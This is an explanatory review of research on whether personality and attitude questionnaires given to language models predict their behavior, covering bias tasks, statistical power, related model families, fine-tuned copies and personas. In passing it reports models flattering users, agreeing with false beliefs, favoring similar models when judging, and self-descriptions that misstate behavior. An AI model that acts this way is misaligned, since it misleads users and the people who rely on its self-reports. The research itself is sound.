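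The study collected about 258,000 questionnaire answers, including answers to a Big Five questionnaire, and 906 sets of human ratings. Two people who rated the same response often disagreed, especially about responsiveness and deference, and the averages were only moderately reliable even with 37 ratings per model. Most of the remaining noise was in the behavior scores, so extra human ratings would have improved the test far more than extra questionnaire runs.

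A sensible compromise is to have people rate a sample of every model's responses to the same prompts, and to use model judges for the rest only if they agree with people on the trait being measured. Here the average judge ratings agreed fairly well with human ratings on guardedness but poorly on deference. Simple counts need the same check. Contreras counted phrases associated with refusal, such as "I can't" and advice to consult a doctor, and found that models that used more of them got lower human ratings for guardedness. The count probably included polite deflections that readers didn't see as guarded.

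### Matching each test with a task

Twenty general prompts may be a poor match for a broad trait. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* instead paired each questionnaire with a task in which research on people gives a reason to expect the attitude to matter. The study covered 17 models:

- Google's Gemma 3 in four sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Llama 3.3 70B
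- Mistral 7B and Mistral Large
- Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in four sizes and Qwen 3 4B
- Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from psychology experiments

Centaur did not follow the task instructions well enough, so the comparison with behavior used the other 16 models. The study by Contreras also included Gemma 3 27B, and it tested newer generations of Gemini, Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen.

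For sexism, the models completed the 22-item Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, which covers both hostility toward women and the belief that women are pure and need men's protection. They also wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men who differed only in name, gender, age and occupation. The researchers counted words that earlier studies had linked to gender stereotypes, such as words about ability or leadership for men and words about warmth for women. They scored each model on how much more often each kind of word appeared in letters for the stereotyped gender. A score of 1 means no difference, and all the models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

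The published word list makes these scores hard to interpret. It counts "her" and "him" as words about warmth and relationships, but not "his". If a model praises a woman for "her strong work ethic" and a man for "his strong work ethic", only the count for women goes up, which raises the model's sexism score even though the praise is the same. Some of the variation between models may therefore come from how often they use pronouns.

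For racism, the models completed the eight-item Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and recommended neighborhoods to people moving to one of ten large US cities. The prompts differed only in whether the user was white or Black. Each neighborhood had an opportunity index that combined seven statistics such as income, rent and unemployment. The behavior score was the difference between the average index of the neighborhoods recommended to white users and those recommended to Black users. It ranged from almost zero for Gemma 3 1B to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. If spread evenly over the seven statistics, a gap of 3.21 is nearly half a standard deviation on each. Comparing recommendations in this way measures unequal treatment more directly than counting words does.

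For morality, the models completed the 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much a respondent values care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. They also gave advice on 227 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance. GPT-4o labeled whether the advice favored the action in line with the moral value, and its labels matched human labels in 88 of 100 sampled cases. This is a narrower task for a model judge than rating responsiveness, because the favored action is usually stated in the advice.

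The questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. The study used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures, not the distances between them. Sexism correlated .47 with racism, support for authority correlated .43 with the protective form of sexism, and concern for fairness correlated −.37 with hostile sexism. But with only 17 models, even the largest correlation has an approximate confidence interval from −.01 to .77. A general tendency to agree could also have contributed to the two positive correlations.

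The questionnaires did much worse at predicting behavior. For both sexism and racism, models with higher questionnaire scores tended to show less of the behavior. The study describes these negative correlations as weak to strong, which in the convention it follows means sizes from about .10 to .70 or more. For the five moral values, the correlations were either negative or weakly positive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the sexism questionnaire, but its reference letters had the highest sexism score of all the models.

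Random variation in the tasks is unlikely to be the main reason. The published averages and standard deviations across five runs imply a reliability of about .83 for the reference letters and .99 for the housing recommendations, although these figures cover only repetitions of the same prompts. The questionnaires are a more likely reason, because some models' trait scores depend heavily on the order of the answer options. When the researchers reversed that order, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19 percent of the sexism items, and Gemma 3 1B never gave the same answer to a racism item.

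The content of the items may explain the negative correlations. A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" is recognizably about prejudice, and developers train models to avoid endorsing such statements, but a request for a reference letter or a list of neighborhoods contains no such cue. More of this training could therefore lower a model's questionnaire scores without making it treat people more equally. Model size could also explain part of the pattern, since larger models within a family tended to have lower test scores and larger housing gaps in the racism data.

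### Comparing self-ratings with known failures

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) collected self-ratings from 22 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Llama 4. Each model rated itself from 0 to 100 on 464 scales between opposites, such as kind and cruel. The researchers compared the resulting profiles with human ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. GPT-5.0's profile was closest to those of characters such as the android Data from *Star Trek*.

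Prama and colleagues then compared the profiles with developers' descriptions of their models and with failures that others had documented. They concluded that hallucination, the confident statement of false information, undermines claims of precision, that sycophancy complicates claims of kindness, and that failures in autonomous tasks contradict claims of obedience.

This comparison tests whether a flattering self-description is accurate at all, which a correlation does not. But documented failures don't provide a behavior score for each model. Every model sometimes states false information, so examples can't show whether models that rate themselves as more precise do this less often. Popular models also receive more testing and press coverage, so a long record of failures may partly reflect that attention. To find out whether models with higher precision ratings make fewer errors, researchers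 would have to give all 22 models the same factual questions and count the errors.

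## How few distinct models there are, and how to get more

The largest of the many-models studies described so far compared questionnaire scores with behavior in only 25 models. A sample this small can detect only strong correlations. Several of the 25 also came from the same developers, so they may provide less information than 25 unrelated models would.

### What a small sample can detect

Researchers usually call a correlation significant if one at least that large, in either direction, would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when there is no true link. For *n* unrelated models they calculate

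t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and compare it with a published threshold, which is 2.07 for 25 models. *Power* is the chance that a study finds a significant correlation when a true one exists.

| Unrelated models | Smallest significant correlation | Power if the true correlation is .20 | Power if the true correlation is .40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | .58 | 9% | 25% |
| 17 | .48 | 12% | 35% |
| 25 | .40 | 16% | 51% |
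| 50 | .28 | 28% | 83% |

Han and colleagues tested 12 models, so a true correlation of .40 would have escaped them about three times out of four. The number of models needed for 80 percent power is approximately

n = 3 + (2.80 / arctanh r)²

where arctanh *r* is ½ × ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For a correlation of .40, arctanh *r* is .424 and *n* is about 47. Contreras gives a similar estimate of about 50. For a correlation of .30 the number rises to 85, and for .20, the benchmark for a broad trait and a single behavior in people, it rises to 194.

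Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 12 models, a correlation must be at least .58 in either direction to be significant, so if the true correlation is .20, every significant positive result is at least 2.9 times the true value. About one significant result in 18 would have the wrong sign. A reader who sees only the significant results from several small studies will greatly overestimate the correlation.

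A result near zero is hard to interpret for the same reason. With 25 models, a correlation of exactly zero has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.40 to .40. Narrowing it to between −.20 and .20 would take about 97 models.

Better measurement can partly make up for a shortage of models. Suppose the true correlation is .40 and the trait scores are almost free of noise, but the behavior scores have a reliability of only .50. The observed correlation will then average about .28, and the study will need about 96 models instead of 47. Collecting more behavior from each model is usually easier than finding another 49 models.

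### Why related models count for less

A *model family* is a set of models from one developer or lineage that share training data, methods or base weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its output. If a researcher tests five models and then adds four exact copies of each under new names, the results table grows from 5 rows to 25 but contains no new information.

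Real relatives are similar, not identical. The *effective sample size* is the number of unrelated models that would give the same precision. If there is no true link and every family has *k* models, it is approximately

effective N = N / [1 + (k − 1) × ρ(trait) × ρ(behavior)]

Here ρ is the similarity within families, meaning the correlation between the scores of two models from the same family.

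The formula follows from *r* being the average product of the models' z-scores. The products for unrelated models vary independently and tend to cancel, but those for models related on both measures tend to have the same sign, with a correlation of ρ(trait) × ρ(behavior). Each model has *k* − 1 such relatives, which multiply the variance of the average by the factor in the brackets.

For 25 models in five families of five, with a similarity of .7 on both measures, the factor is 1 + 4 × .49 = 2.96, and the effective sample size is about 8. A correlation must therefore reach about .7 to be significant. If no link existed, a researcher who used the ordinary threshold of .40 would still find a significant one 25% to 33% of the time.

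Adding models from the same families barely increases the effective sample size. One more model in each family would bring the sample to 30 but raise the effective size only from 8.4 to 8.7. Even with thousands of models from those five families, the effective size could not exceed 5/.49, or about 10. Adding one model from each of five new developers instead would raise it to about 11.

When families differ in size, *k* − 1 becomes the average number of relatives each model has in the study. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* examined the behavior of 16 models from only four developers, so each model had an average of 3.6 relatives. If the similarity between relatives were .7 on both measures, the 16 models would count as about six unrelated models. Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers, 13 of which supplied a single model, so each model had only about one relative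 on average. At the same similarity, those 25 would count as about 17 unrelated models.

The loss is large only if both similarities are high, because the formula multiplies them. The scores Contreras published for individual models allow a rough check. The three Claude models had nearly identical z-scores for self-reported deference (1.42, 1.55 and 1.61), but their human ratings were more spread out (−0.56, −0.17 and −1.16). Across the study's 13 pairs of models from the same developer and all five traits, the average similarity was about .37 for self-reports and −.06 for human ratings.

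This evidence suggests that similarity between models in the same family only slightly reduced the precision of Contreras's comparison with human ratings. But thirteen pairs allow only a crude estimate, and noise in the ratings could have hidden some similarity in behavior. A study with more reliable behavior scores could find more similarity within families.

### How closely language models resemble one another

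Developers rarely publish full details of their training data, so company names are an imperfect guide to how closely models are related. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) estimated relatedness from the models' output, using a method from population genetics. They took passages from collections of mathematics and computer code, cut each off partway, and had every model continue it. They treated each passage as a gene and each continuation as a variant of that gene, comparing only the first four characters because models divide words into pieces differently.

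If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of runs in which two models produce a given continuation, the similarity is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

with sums over all passages and continuations. Suppose there is one passage with two possible continuations. If one model produces them in 90 and 10 percent of runs and another in 60 and 40 percent, *S* is .58/.65, or about .89. Two models with the same percentages would get 1. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 passages with 32 runs each, which makes 4,096 short queries per model.

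They applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. It correctly reconstructed the family tree of five Mistral 7B descendants from the mathematics passages, matching the history their creators had published. In the full set, models mostly clustered by family, but some families overlapped. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models appeared close together although they come from different organizations, probably because their developers had all used versions of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

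Yax and colleagues also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores. They trained a statistical model on all families but one, then predicted the scores of the family left out. Across six benchmarks and both sets of passages, predicted and actual scores correlated .68 on average. Models that write similarly therefore tend to have similar abilities. The study didn't include questionnaires, so we don't yet know whether they also have similar trait scores.

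Models can also be compared by their mistakes, since two good models will agree on many questions simply because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) took multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. Among 349 open models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guesses. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) also found systematic correlations between models' wrong answers and used them to group the models.

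Sharing a developer explained only part of this agreement, raising it by about 2 percentage points in a regression on the 71 models. Accuracy mattered more. The regression predicts about 74 percent agreement between two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with about 62 percent between two models of average accuracy from the same company. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9 percent of their shared mistakes, although the two have no publicly stated connection. A researcher who sorted models by developer would treat them as unrelated.

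Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance. The measure subtracts this chance agreement, counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounts for how much probability each model assigns to each option. By this measure, too, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

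Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges tend to favor models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent. After controlling for accuracy, judges' marks still correlated with the tested model's similarity to the judge, at between .35 and .65. Contreras didn't let judges assess their own developers' models, but this doesn't remove a preference for similar models from other developers.

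Clusters of unusually similar models, such as families, reduce the effective sample size. A tendency that every model shares equally doesn't affect the correlation. But if all models become more alike, the differences between them shrink while the measurement noise stays the same, so reliability falls.

### Analyzing related models

Linguists have dealt with this problem for decades, because related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, like two versions of Claude, are not independent data points. In *Phylogenetic typology*, Jäger and Wahle (2021) describe several remedies, the simplest of which is to take one language from each family.

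Keeping one model per developer would leave 17 of the models that Contreras tested and raise the smallest significant correlation from .40 to .48. The result would also depend on which models the researcher kept. Four developers supplied more than one model (four, three, three and two), so there are 72 possible selections. Running the analysis on all 72 would show how much the choice matters, but the selections share too many models for the results to count as separate evidence. This approach also discards all comparisons between models from the same developer.

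*Cluster-robust standard errors* let the analysis keep every model. To estimate uncertainty, an ordinary regression that allows for unequal noise multiplies each model's deviation on the trait by its prediction error, squares each product, and sums the squares. The cluster-robust version adds up the products within each family before squaring. If models in a family tend to err in the same direction, their errors accumulate and the standard error grows. The method works well with several dozen families, but with only a few it often makes results look more precise than they are.

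The researcher also has to cluster at the right level. Contreras clustered the 906 sets of human ratings by model, which accounts for multiple ratings of the same model but treats two Claude models as unrelated. With 25 models, the conclusion can also depend on the method. Verbosity was significant with standard errors clustered by model (*p* = .011), but not when Contreras repeatedly resampled whole models, or in a regression with separate random effects for models, responses and raters (*p* = .10).

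#### Leaving out one family at a time

A *leave-one-family-out check* repeats the analysis once per developer, leaving out that developer's models each time. Across the 17 repetitions, the correlation between self-reported and human-rated verbosity ranged from .20 to .47, and the correlation between self-reported responsiveness and the judges' ratings ranged from .47 to .59. No correlation with an absolute value of at least .20 changed sign.

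Contreras also repeated the factor analysis that had produced the five traits, leaving out one company's models at a time, and compared the results with the original using a congruence coefficient. The coefficient equals 1 when two analyses give the items the same pattern of weights, and values of .95 or more conventionally mean that the factors are equivalent. It fell to .81 for guardedness without Anthropic's three models, to .84 for boldness without Google's three, and to .61 for verbosity without OpenAI's four. OpenAI's models therefore influenced both which items made up the verbosity score and how well that score predicted behavior.

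This check shows whether a result depends on one developer. It measures precision poorly, because any two repetitions share most of their models. For verbosity, the range of .20 to .47 is much narrower than the confidence interval of −.18 to .70. The check can also miss a pattern that two similar developers produce together, because at least one of them is always in the data.

#### Using the whole family tree

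Biologists face the same difficulty with species. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein described an extreme case in which an ancestor splits into two lineages and each later produces 20 similar species. If one lineage happened to evolve larger bodies and longer lives, a plot of all 40 species would show a strong correlation between size and lifespan, even though it came from a single split.

Felsenstein's solution was to analyze differences between relatives. The researcher subtracts the scores of one species from those of its closest relative, then compares their estimated ancestor with the next closest branch, and continues down to the root of the tree. Each difference reflects only the changes since two branches separated, so the differences are independent if the tree is correct and traits drift at random. Forty species give 39 differences. The researcher divides each difference by the amount of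 change expected since the branches separated, then tests whether the two traits tend to change together. *Phylogenetic regression* generalizes this by including the expected similarity of every pair of species in the model.

For example, all three Claude models rated themselves less guarded than the average model, while human raters put two of them above average. But the three models fall in the same order on both measures, with Sonnet 4.6 lowest, Opus 4.6 in the middle and Haiku 4.5 highest. When the published scores are taken as deviations from each developer's average, self-ratings and human ratings correlate at about .43 across the four developers with several models, compared with −.14 for the raw scores of all 25 models. However, twelve models provide little evidence, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the .43 runs from about −.32 to .85.

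Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows how much the choice of analysis can matter in a large sample. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct speech sounds (r = .39). Jäger then used a family tree based on vocabulary to separate changes within lineages from differences between families. The correlation between families was .58, but along the branches, changes in the number of speakers and changes in the number of sounds had a correlation of only −.04, with an interval that included zero. Jäger attributes the correlation between families to a third factor, probably geography combined with historical accident.

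Languages that put grammatical markers at the start of words tend to use prepositions, and languages that put them at the end tend to place the equivalent word after the noun. This link also survived, with a correlation across 422 languages of .73 between families and .35 along the branches, and both intervals excluded zero. A simpler analysis that grouped languages by family but ignored the tree gave an interval of −.67 to .98 for the correlation within families. The branching structure therefore added useful information, but no questionnaire study has close to 422 models.

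A family tree is also less suitable for language models than for species. Yax and colleagues point out that the standard methods assume ancestors are extinct, whereas an ancestor such as Mistral 7B may be among the models tested. Developers can merge the weights of two models or train one model on the output of another, which resembles the borrowing between neighboring languages that Jäger warns a tree cannot capture. A regression can use measured similarities between pairs of models instead of a tree. But chat services add hidden text to prompts, which distorts the similarities that Yax and colleagues calculate. Similarity in completing mathematics or code may also be a poor guide to similarity in deference.

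These measurements may be most useful before a study begins. Kim and colleagues note that one leaderboard lists more than 2,000 models. But many models are modified copies of a few base models. A researcher could measure the similarity of several hundred candidates and choose a set in which few are closely related.

### Training models to serve as cases

Researchers can also create new cases by *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They make several copies of one model, train each to behave differently, and then measure self-description and behavior in every copy. The copies start with the same weights, so size and original training data can't explain any differences between them.

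In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues used this approach to test whether models can describe behavior they learned only from examples. They fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about economic decisions. For some copies, the example answers always favored the riskier option, and for others, the safer one. The examples never described this pattern or mentioned risk.

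The copies trained on risky choices then described themselves as bold and rated themselves higher on risk-taking, while those trained on safe choices described themselves as cautious. The self-ratings also correlated with the copies' choices between gambles. In another experiment, copies trained to write code with security flaws rated their own code as less secure. The training examples contained no self-descriptions, so training on behavior alone changed what the models reported about themselves.

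*BIG5-CHAT*, by Li and colleagues, trained models to have broad traits instead of to make one kind of choice. The researchers generated about 100,000 dialogues in which speakers were high or low on one of the Big Five traits, drawing on text written by people with known personality scores, and fine-tuned Llama 3 models on them. Fine-tuning changed the models' questionnaire scores more effectively than describing a personality in the prompt did. Models trained to be more conscientious and agreeable, or less extraverted and neurotic, also did better on reasoning tests.

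This links a trained personality to performance on a different kind of task, so it is more informative than a change in conversational style. But better reasoning is an ambiguous criterion for a trait such as conscientiousness. Training on dialogues from careless speakers might teach a model to answer carelessly, or it might just make the model worse at reasoning. Tasks in which carefulness and ability lead to different outcomes would separate these explanations.

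In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to respond more warmly: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen. They compared each model with its original version on tasks that included factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice. The warm versions had error rates about 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. Versions trained to be colder did not show the same loss of accuracy, so fine-tuning alone probably doesn't explain it.

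The study gives strong evidence that training for one trait can change other behavior. But it measured warmth from the wording of the models' replies, not with a self-report questionnaire, so it doesn't test whether a self-reported warmth score would have predicted the errors. Giving the original, warm and cold versions a questionnaire would be a simple way to find out. For any claim about models in general, the sample is the five base models. If training had no real effect, all five would still change in the same direction by chance about 6 percent of the time.

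#### What fine-tuning can establish about cause

When researchers decide which copy of a model gets which training, a difference in behavior between the copies must come from the training or from chance. Comparing released models can't establish this, because their developers changed many things at once. But if training changes both self-description and behavior, a correlation between the two doesn't show that a model acts boldly because it describes itself as bold.

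A researcher could test whether self-description affects behavior by training some copies of a model only to describe themselves as bold and checking whether their choices change. Betley and colleagues tested the reverse, whether training a behavior changes self-description. If self-description had no effect on behavior, a developer could train a reckless model to describe itself as cautious on questionnaires without making it safer.

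The strength of the correlation also depends on how different the training sets are. Suppose half the copies learn to take risks and half learn to avoid them, and the two groups differ by four within-group standard deviations on both self-ratings and behavior. The group difference then accounts for 80 percent of the variance in each score, so the correlation across all copies would be about .80 even if self-ratings were unrelated to behavior within both groups. Intermediate levels of training, such as mixtures with 25, 50 and 75 percent risky answers, make a harder test because the questionnaire has to detect smaller differences.

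Trained copies can be related too. Twenty copies trained on the same examples with different random seeds are repeated measurements of one training set, so they can't show whether a result would hold for other examples. A thousand copies of GPT-4o share that model's way of connecting behavior with self-description.

Released models may lack that connection. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, one narrow change in training changed both measures. Commercial developers train models directly on how to describe themselves, and use separate examples and safety rules to shape their behavior. These influences can change self-description and behavior in different ways. This may be why self-ratings can track behavior among trained copies of one model but barely did so among the 25 released models that Contreras tested. Experimental training can also make models differ more in a single trait than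 commercial models do.

A stronger design would start with base models from several developers and train each on the same range of examples. Five base models and ten training sets would give 50 copies. The regression that separates links within and between groups could then estimate the link between trait scores and behavior within each base model and how much it varies among the five. Testing the five unmodified models too would show how far the differences created by training exceed those already present. Comparing them with a copy of each trained on examples unrelated to the trait would show how much fine-tuning alone changes the scores.

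## Comparing many personas played by one model

Writing fifty character descriptions takes far less work than training fifty copies of a model, so a study that compares personas played by one model can easily have hundreds of cases.

### From descriptions to a correlation

The researcher starts with a set of persona descriptions, such as "I run a small bakery and check the accounts every evening." The researcher puts each description before every questionnaire item and, in a separate conversation, before the criterion task. The results go into the same table as in a many-models design, with one row per description instead of one per model.

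Testing many personas lets a study detect much weaker correlations between trait scores and behavior. The smallest significant correlation drops from .40 with 25 unrelated models to .16 with 150 unrelated personas and about .06 with 1,000. The design also gives the researcher as much control as training copies of one model does, because any difference in behavior between two personas must come from the text of their descriptions or from chance.

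The correlation across personas shows whether descriptions that raise the trait score also raise the behavior. It doesn't show whether the model's score without a description predicts its behavior, and a model can produce a strong correlation just by following its prompt.

### Fifty biographies and 1,250 response profiles

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues used a version of this design in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. They took 50 short biographies from an existing collection of dialogues, with sentences such as "I like to remodel homes." They combined each biography with five ways of introducing a questionnaire item and five endings that listed the answer options. One ending ran from 1 for "very inaccurate" to 5 for "very accurate", and another from A for "strongly disagree" to E for "strongly agree". They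 called the resulting 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) simulated response profiles.

They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families, six of them base models and the rest instruction-tuned. Each model answered 419 items under every profile, or 523,750 answers per model. The researchers presented each item separately and chose the answer option that the model rated most probable. The items came from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 scales that served as external criteria:

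- positive and negative emotion, for extraversion and neuroticism
- physical aggression, verbal aggression, anger and hostility, for agreeableness
- the values of achievement, conformity and security, for conscientiousness
- confidence in one's own creativity and seeing oneself as creative, for openness

The two Big Five questionnaires hardly agreed in the base models, with average correlations between −.01 and .05, but the average was .90 in GPT-4o and the largest instruction-tuned PaLM model. The tuned models also did much better on the external criteria. In the largest PaLM model, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement, .73 with conformity and .59 with security.

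However, all 11 criteria were themselves questionnaires. A persona that rates itself as kind and also denies getting into fights has described itself consistently, but its behavior in a conflict hasn't been tested. The correlations show that a model can keep a character consistent across questionnaires, but not whether it would act in character.

The 1,250 profiles also contain only 50 characters. The rest of the variation comes from wording, and the same wording appeared in both questionnaires. If a model tends to choose higher options when they are labeled with letters, that tendency can raise both scores and create a correlation unrelated to character. Averaging scores across the 25 wordings of each biography before correlating would remove most of this problem. The larger correlations would probably still be well above zero in the smaller sample. With 50 cases, a correlation of .74 has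 a 95 percent confidence interval from about .58 to .84.

#### From questionnaires to social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues added a writing task because questionnaires might agree only because they share a format. They described characters using 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for low and high extraversion, and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Five traits at nine levels each, combined with the 50 biographies, gave 2,250 descriptions. Four models wrote social media updates as these characters, and the research program Apply Magic Sauce estimated personality from the text.

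Questionnaire scores correlated .67 on average with the program's estimates from the social media posts, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. This is better evidence than a second questionnaire would provide, because the model had to write open-ended text. But the adjectives in the prompt specified what kind of person to portray, and the posts gave the model a direct opportunity to portray that person. Characters with the highest prompted neuroticism often used words such as "nervous", "stressed" and "depressed", which are close to the adjectives in their descriptions.

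The data would allow a harder test. Each prompted level had 50 biographies, so a researcher could hold the adjectives constant and check whether the biographies with higher questionnaire scores also led to more extraverted or more anxious posts. A positive correlation would show that the questionnaire predicts differences in the posts that the adjectives can't.

### An agreeable persona and sycophancy

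A task with a less obvious answer gave a very different result. Han and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models a description of an agreeable character, then measured sycophancy and self-reported agreeableness. They used three prompt styles from earlier research and three sets of keywords, such as "agreeable, cooperative, empathetic". They compared these runs with runs that had only a neutral system prompt.

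They analyzed the results with logistic regression, which estimates the odds of one of two outcomes. The outcome was whether a run had the persona, and the predictors were that run's scores. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a run scoring one standard deviation higher had about 52 times the odds (e^3.95) of being a persona run, if its other trait scores were the same. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which raises the odds by only 3 percent and could easily be due to chance.

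Across the three prompt styles, the coefficients ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy. At least one of the sycophancy coefficients was statistically significant, so the persona may have had a small effect. A second experiment used a disciplined, goal-oriented persona. Self-reported self-regulation was again associated with the persona, with coefficients from 2.2 to 2.9, but the number of cards that models turned over in the gambling game was not.

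The contrast between 3.95 and 0.03 may exaggerate the underlying change. The logistic coefficient of 3.95 reflects how easily self-reports reveal the persona, not how many points the score rose. Such a coefficient grows without limit as two groups stop overlapping, so a persona that adds half a point to a score that otherwise hardly varies can produce a very large one.

The agreeable persona may also have had little room to change behavior. Instruction-tuned models already describe themselves as agreeable, and if they gave way to users in most dilemmas without a persona, an agreeable one could not have increased that rate much. The result is still good evidence that a large shift in self-description can leave behavior nearly unchanged, but the study had no disagreeable persona, which would have made a more demanding test.

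### Personas in cooperation games

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026), published in *Scientific Reports*, included a disagreeable character, which changed behavior a great deal. Hedrih (2026) summarized the study for general readers in *How steering an AI’s personality changes the way it interacts with others*.

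Sakai and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 the Big Five Inventory five times each. The models then played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The models played ten-round games against five fixed strategies, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

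In the main experiment, the prompt listed a score for each Big Five trait. The researchers changed one trait to 1 or 5 and kept the other four at the model's measured averages. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in all ten rounds earns 14 points, while cooperating in all ten earns 30. Changing the other traits had little effect, apart from a weaker effect of extraversion in GPT-3.5-turbo.

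Raising agreeableness to 5 had a smaller effect than lowering it to 1. The models had given themselves scores between 4.15 and 4.31, so raising the score to 5 changed it by less than one point, while lowering it to 1 changed it by more than three. Han and colleagues tested only increases, which could only be small. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, although the tasks also differ. "Cooperate" is almost a synonym for agreeable behavior, but it is less clear how a compassionate character should respond when someone disagrees about a moral dilemma.

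Neither experiment alone establishes a link between traits and behavior. Sakai and colleagues wrote the trait score into the prompt and didn't repeat the questionnaire under the new descriptions, so they showed that a description changes behavior but didn't test whether a questionnaire score predicts it. Giving the questionnaire under all ten descriptions would have provided the scores needed for that test.

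In another part of their study, they told each model the scores it had just given itself and had it play again. If those scores described how the model already played, repeating them should have changed little. Instead, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that always defected or chose at random, and earned less as a result. GPT-5 changed little against opponents that always defected but cooperated almost all the time with cooperative and reciprocating opponents, whereas before it had tended to defect against them in the last round. Mentioning personality at all may have made the models treat the game as a test of character.

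The direction of a persona's effect also varies between models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compared cooperative and selfish personas in five models at ten payoff sizes. At the eight larger sizes, the cooperative persona raised cooperation in Gemini and Claude and made no difference in GPT. Qwen and Grok cooperated substantially more with the selfish persona at every payoff size, and Gemini and Claude also cooperated more with it when the payoffs were fractions of a point. The study doesn't establish why. Questionnaire scores that rise with a cooperative description would predict cooperation in some of these models and defection in others, so a study of many personas in one model needs to be repeated in several models.

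Researchers can also shift a trait without describing it in the prompt, by changing the model's internal activity while it produces text. This is called *representation engineering*. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), steering toward agreeableness made models easier to exploit, and steering toward agreeableness and conscientiousness made them lie less. These results suggest that agreeableness can affect cooperation even when a model has no description of itself to act out.

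### Chatbots with designed personalities

In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether questionnaires capture how a chatbot's personality comes across to users, which is usually what its developer cares about. They created 500 chatbots with various personality designs, and each design served as a case. According to *can chatbots take personality tests*, a summary by the software company PromptLayer, 500 people then talked with the chatbots and rated their personalities.

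The chatbots answered similar questionnaire items consistently, but their scores didn't always match people's impressions, and the match depended on the task. A chatbot designed to be agreeable could score high on agreeableness but seem less agreeable in a job interview. A formal interview gives a character fewer opportunities to be warm than a social media post does, which may partly explain the gap between this result and the correlation of .67 in the writing task.

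Noise in the ratings could be another reason for a weak correlation between questionnaire scores and ratings. If each chatbot had only one rater, whose ratings had a reliability of .3, and the questionnaire had a reliability of .9, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about .52. Having several people rate each of 100 chatbots could be more informative than having one person rate each of 500.

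### Why extreme personas raise the correlation

As with trained copies of a model, the correlation depends on how far apart the researcher makes the cases, even if the trait has exactly the same effect on behavior. Suppose every extra point on a risk-taking questionnaire goes with two more cards in the gambling game, and everything else that affects the number of cards has a standard deviation of 4. If *s* is the standard deviation of the trait scores across cases, then

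r = 2s / √[(2s)² + 4²]

The spread of the trait scores determines the result.

| Cases | Standard deviation of trait scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns of a model without a persona | 0.2 | .10 |
| Characters who differ as much as people do | 0.8 | .37 |
| Half the characters at 1 and half at 5 | 2.0 | .71 |

The first two spreads are realistic. When Sakai and colleagues repeated the Big Five Inventory, the standard deviations within a model ranged from 0.04 to 0.31, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 in the human data they cite. A study with extreme personas would report a strong link and one with ordinary characters a moderate one, even though a one-point difference on the questionnaire corresponds to a two-card difference in both studies.

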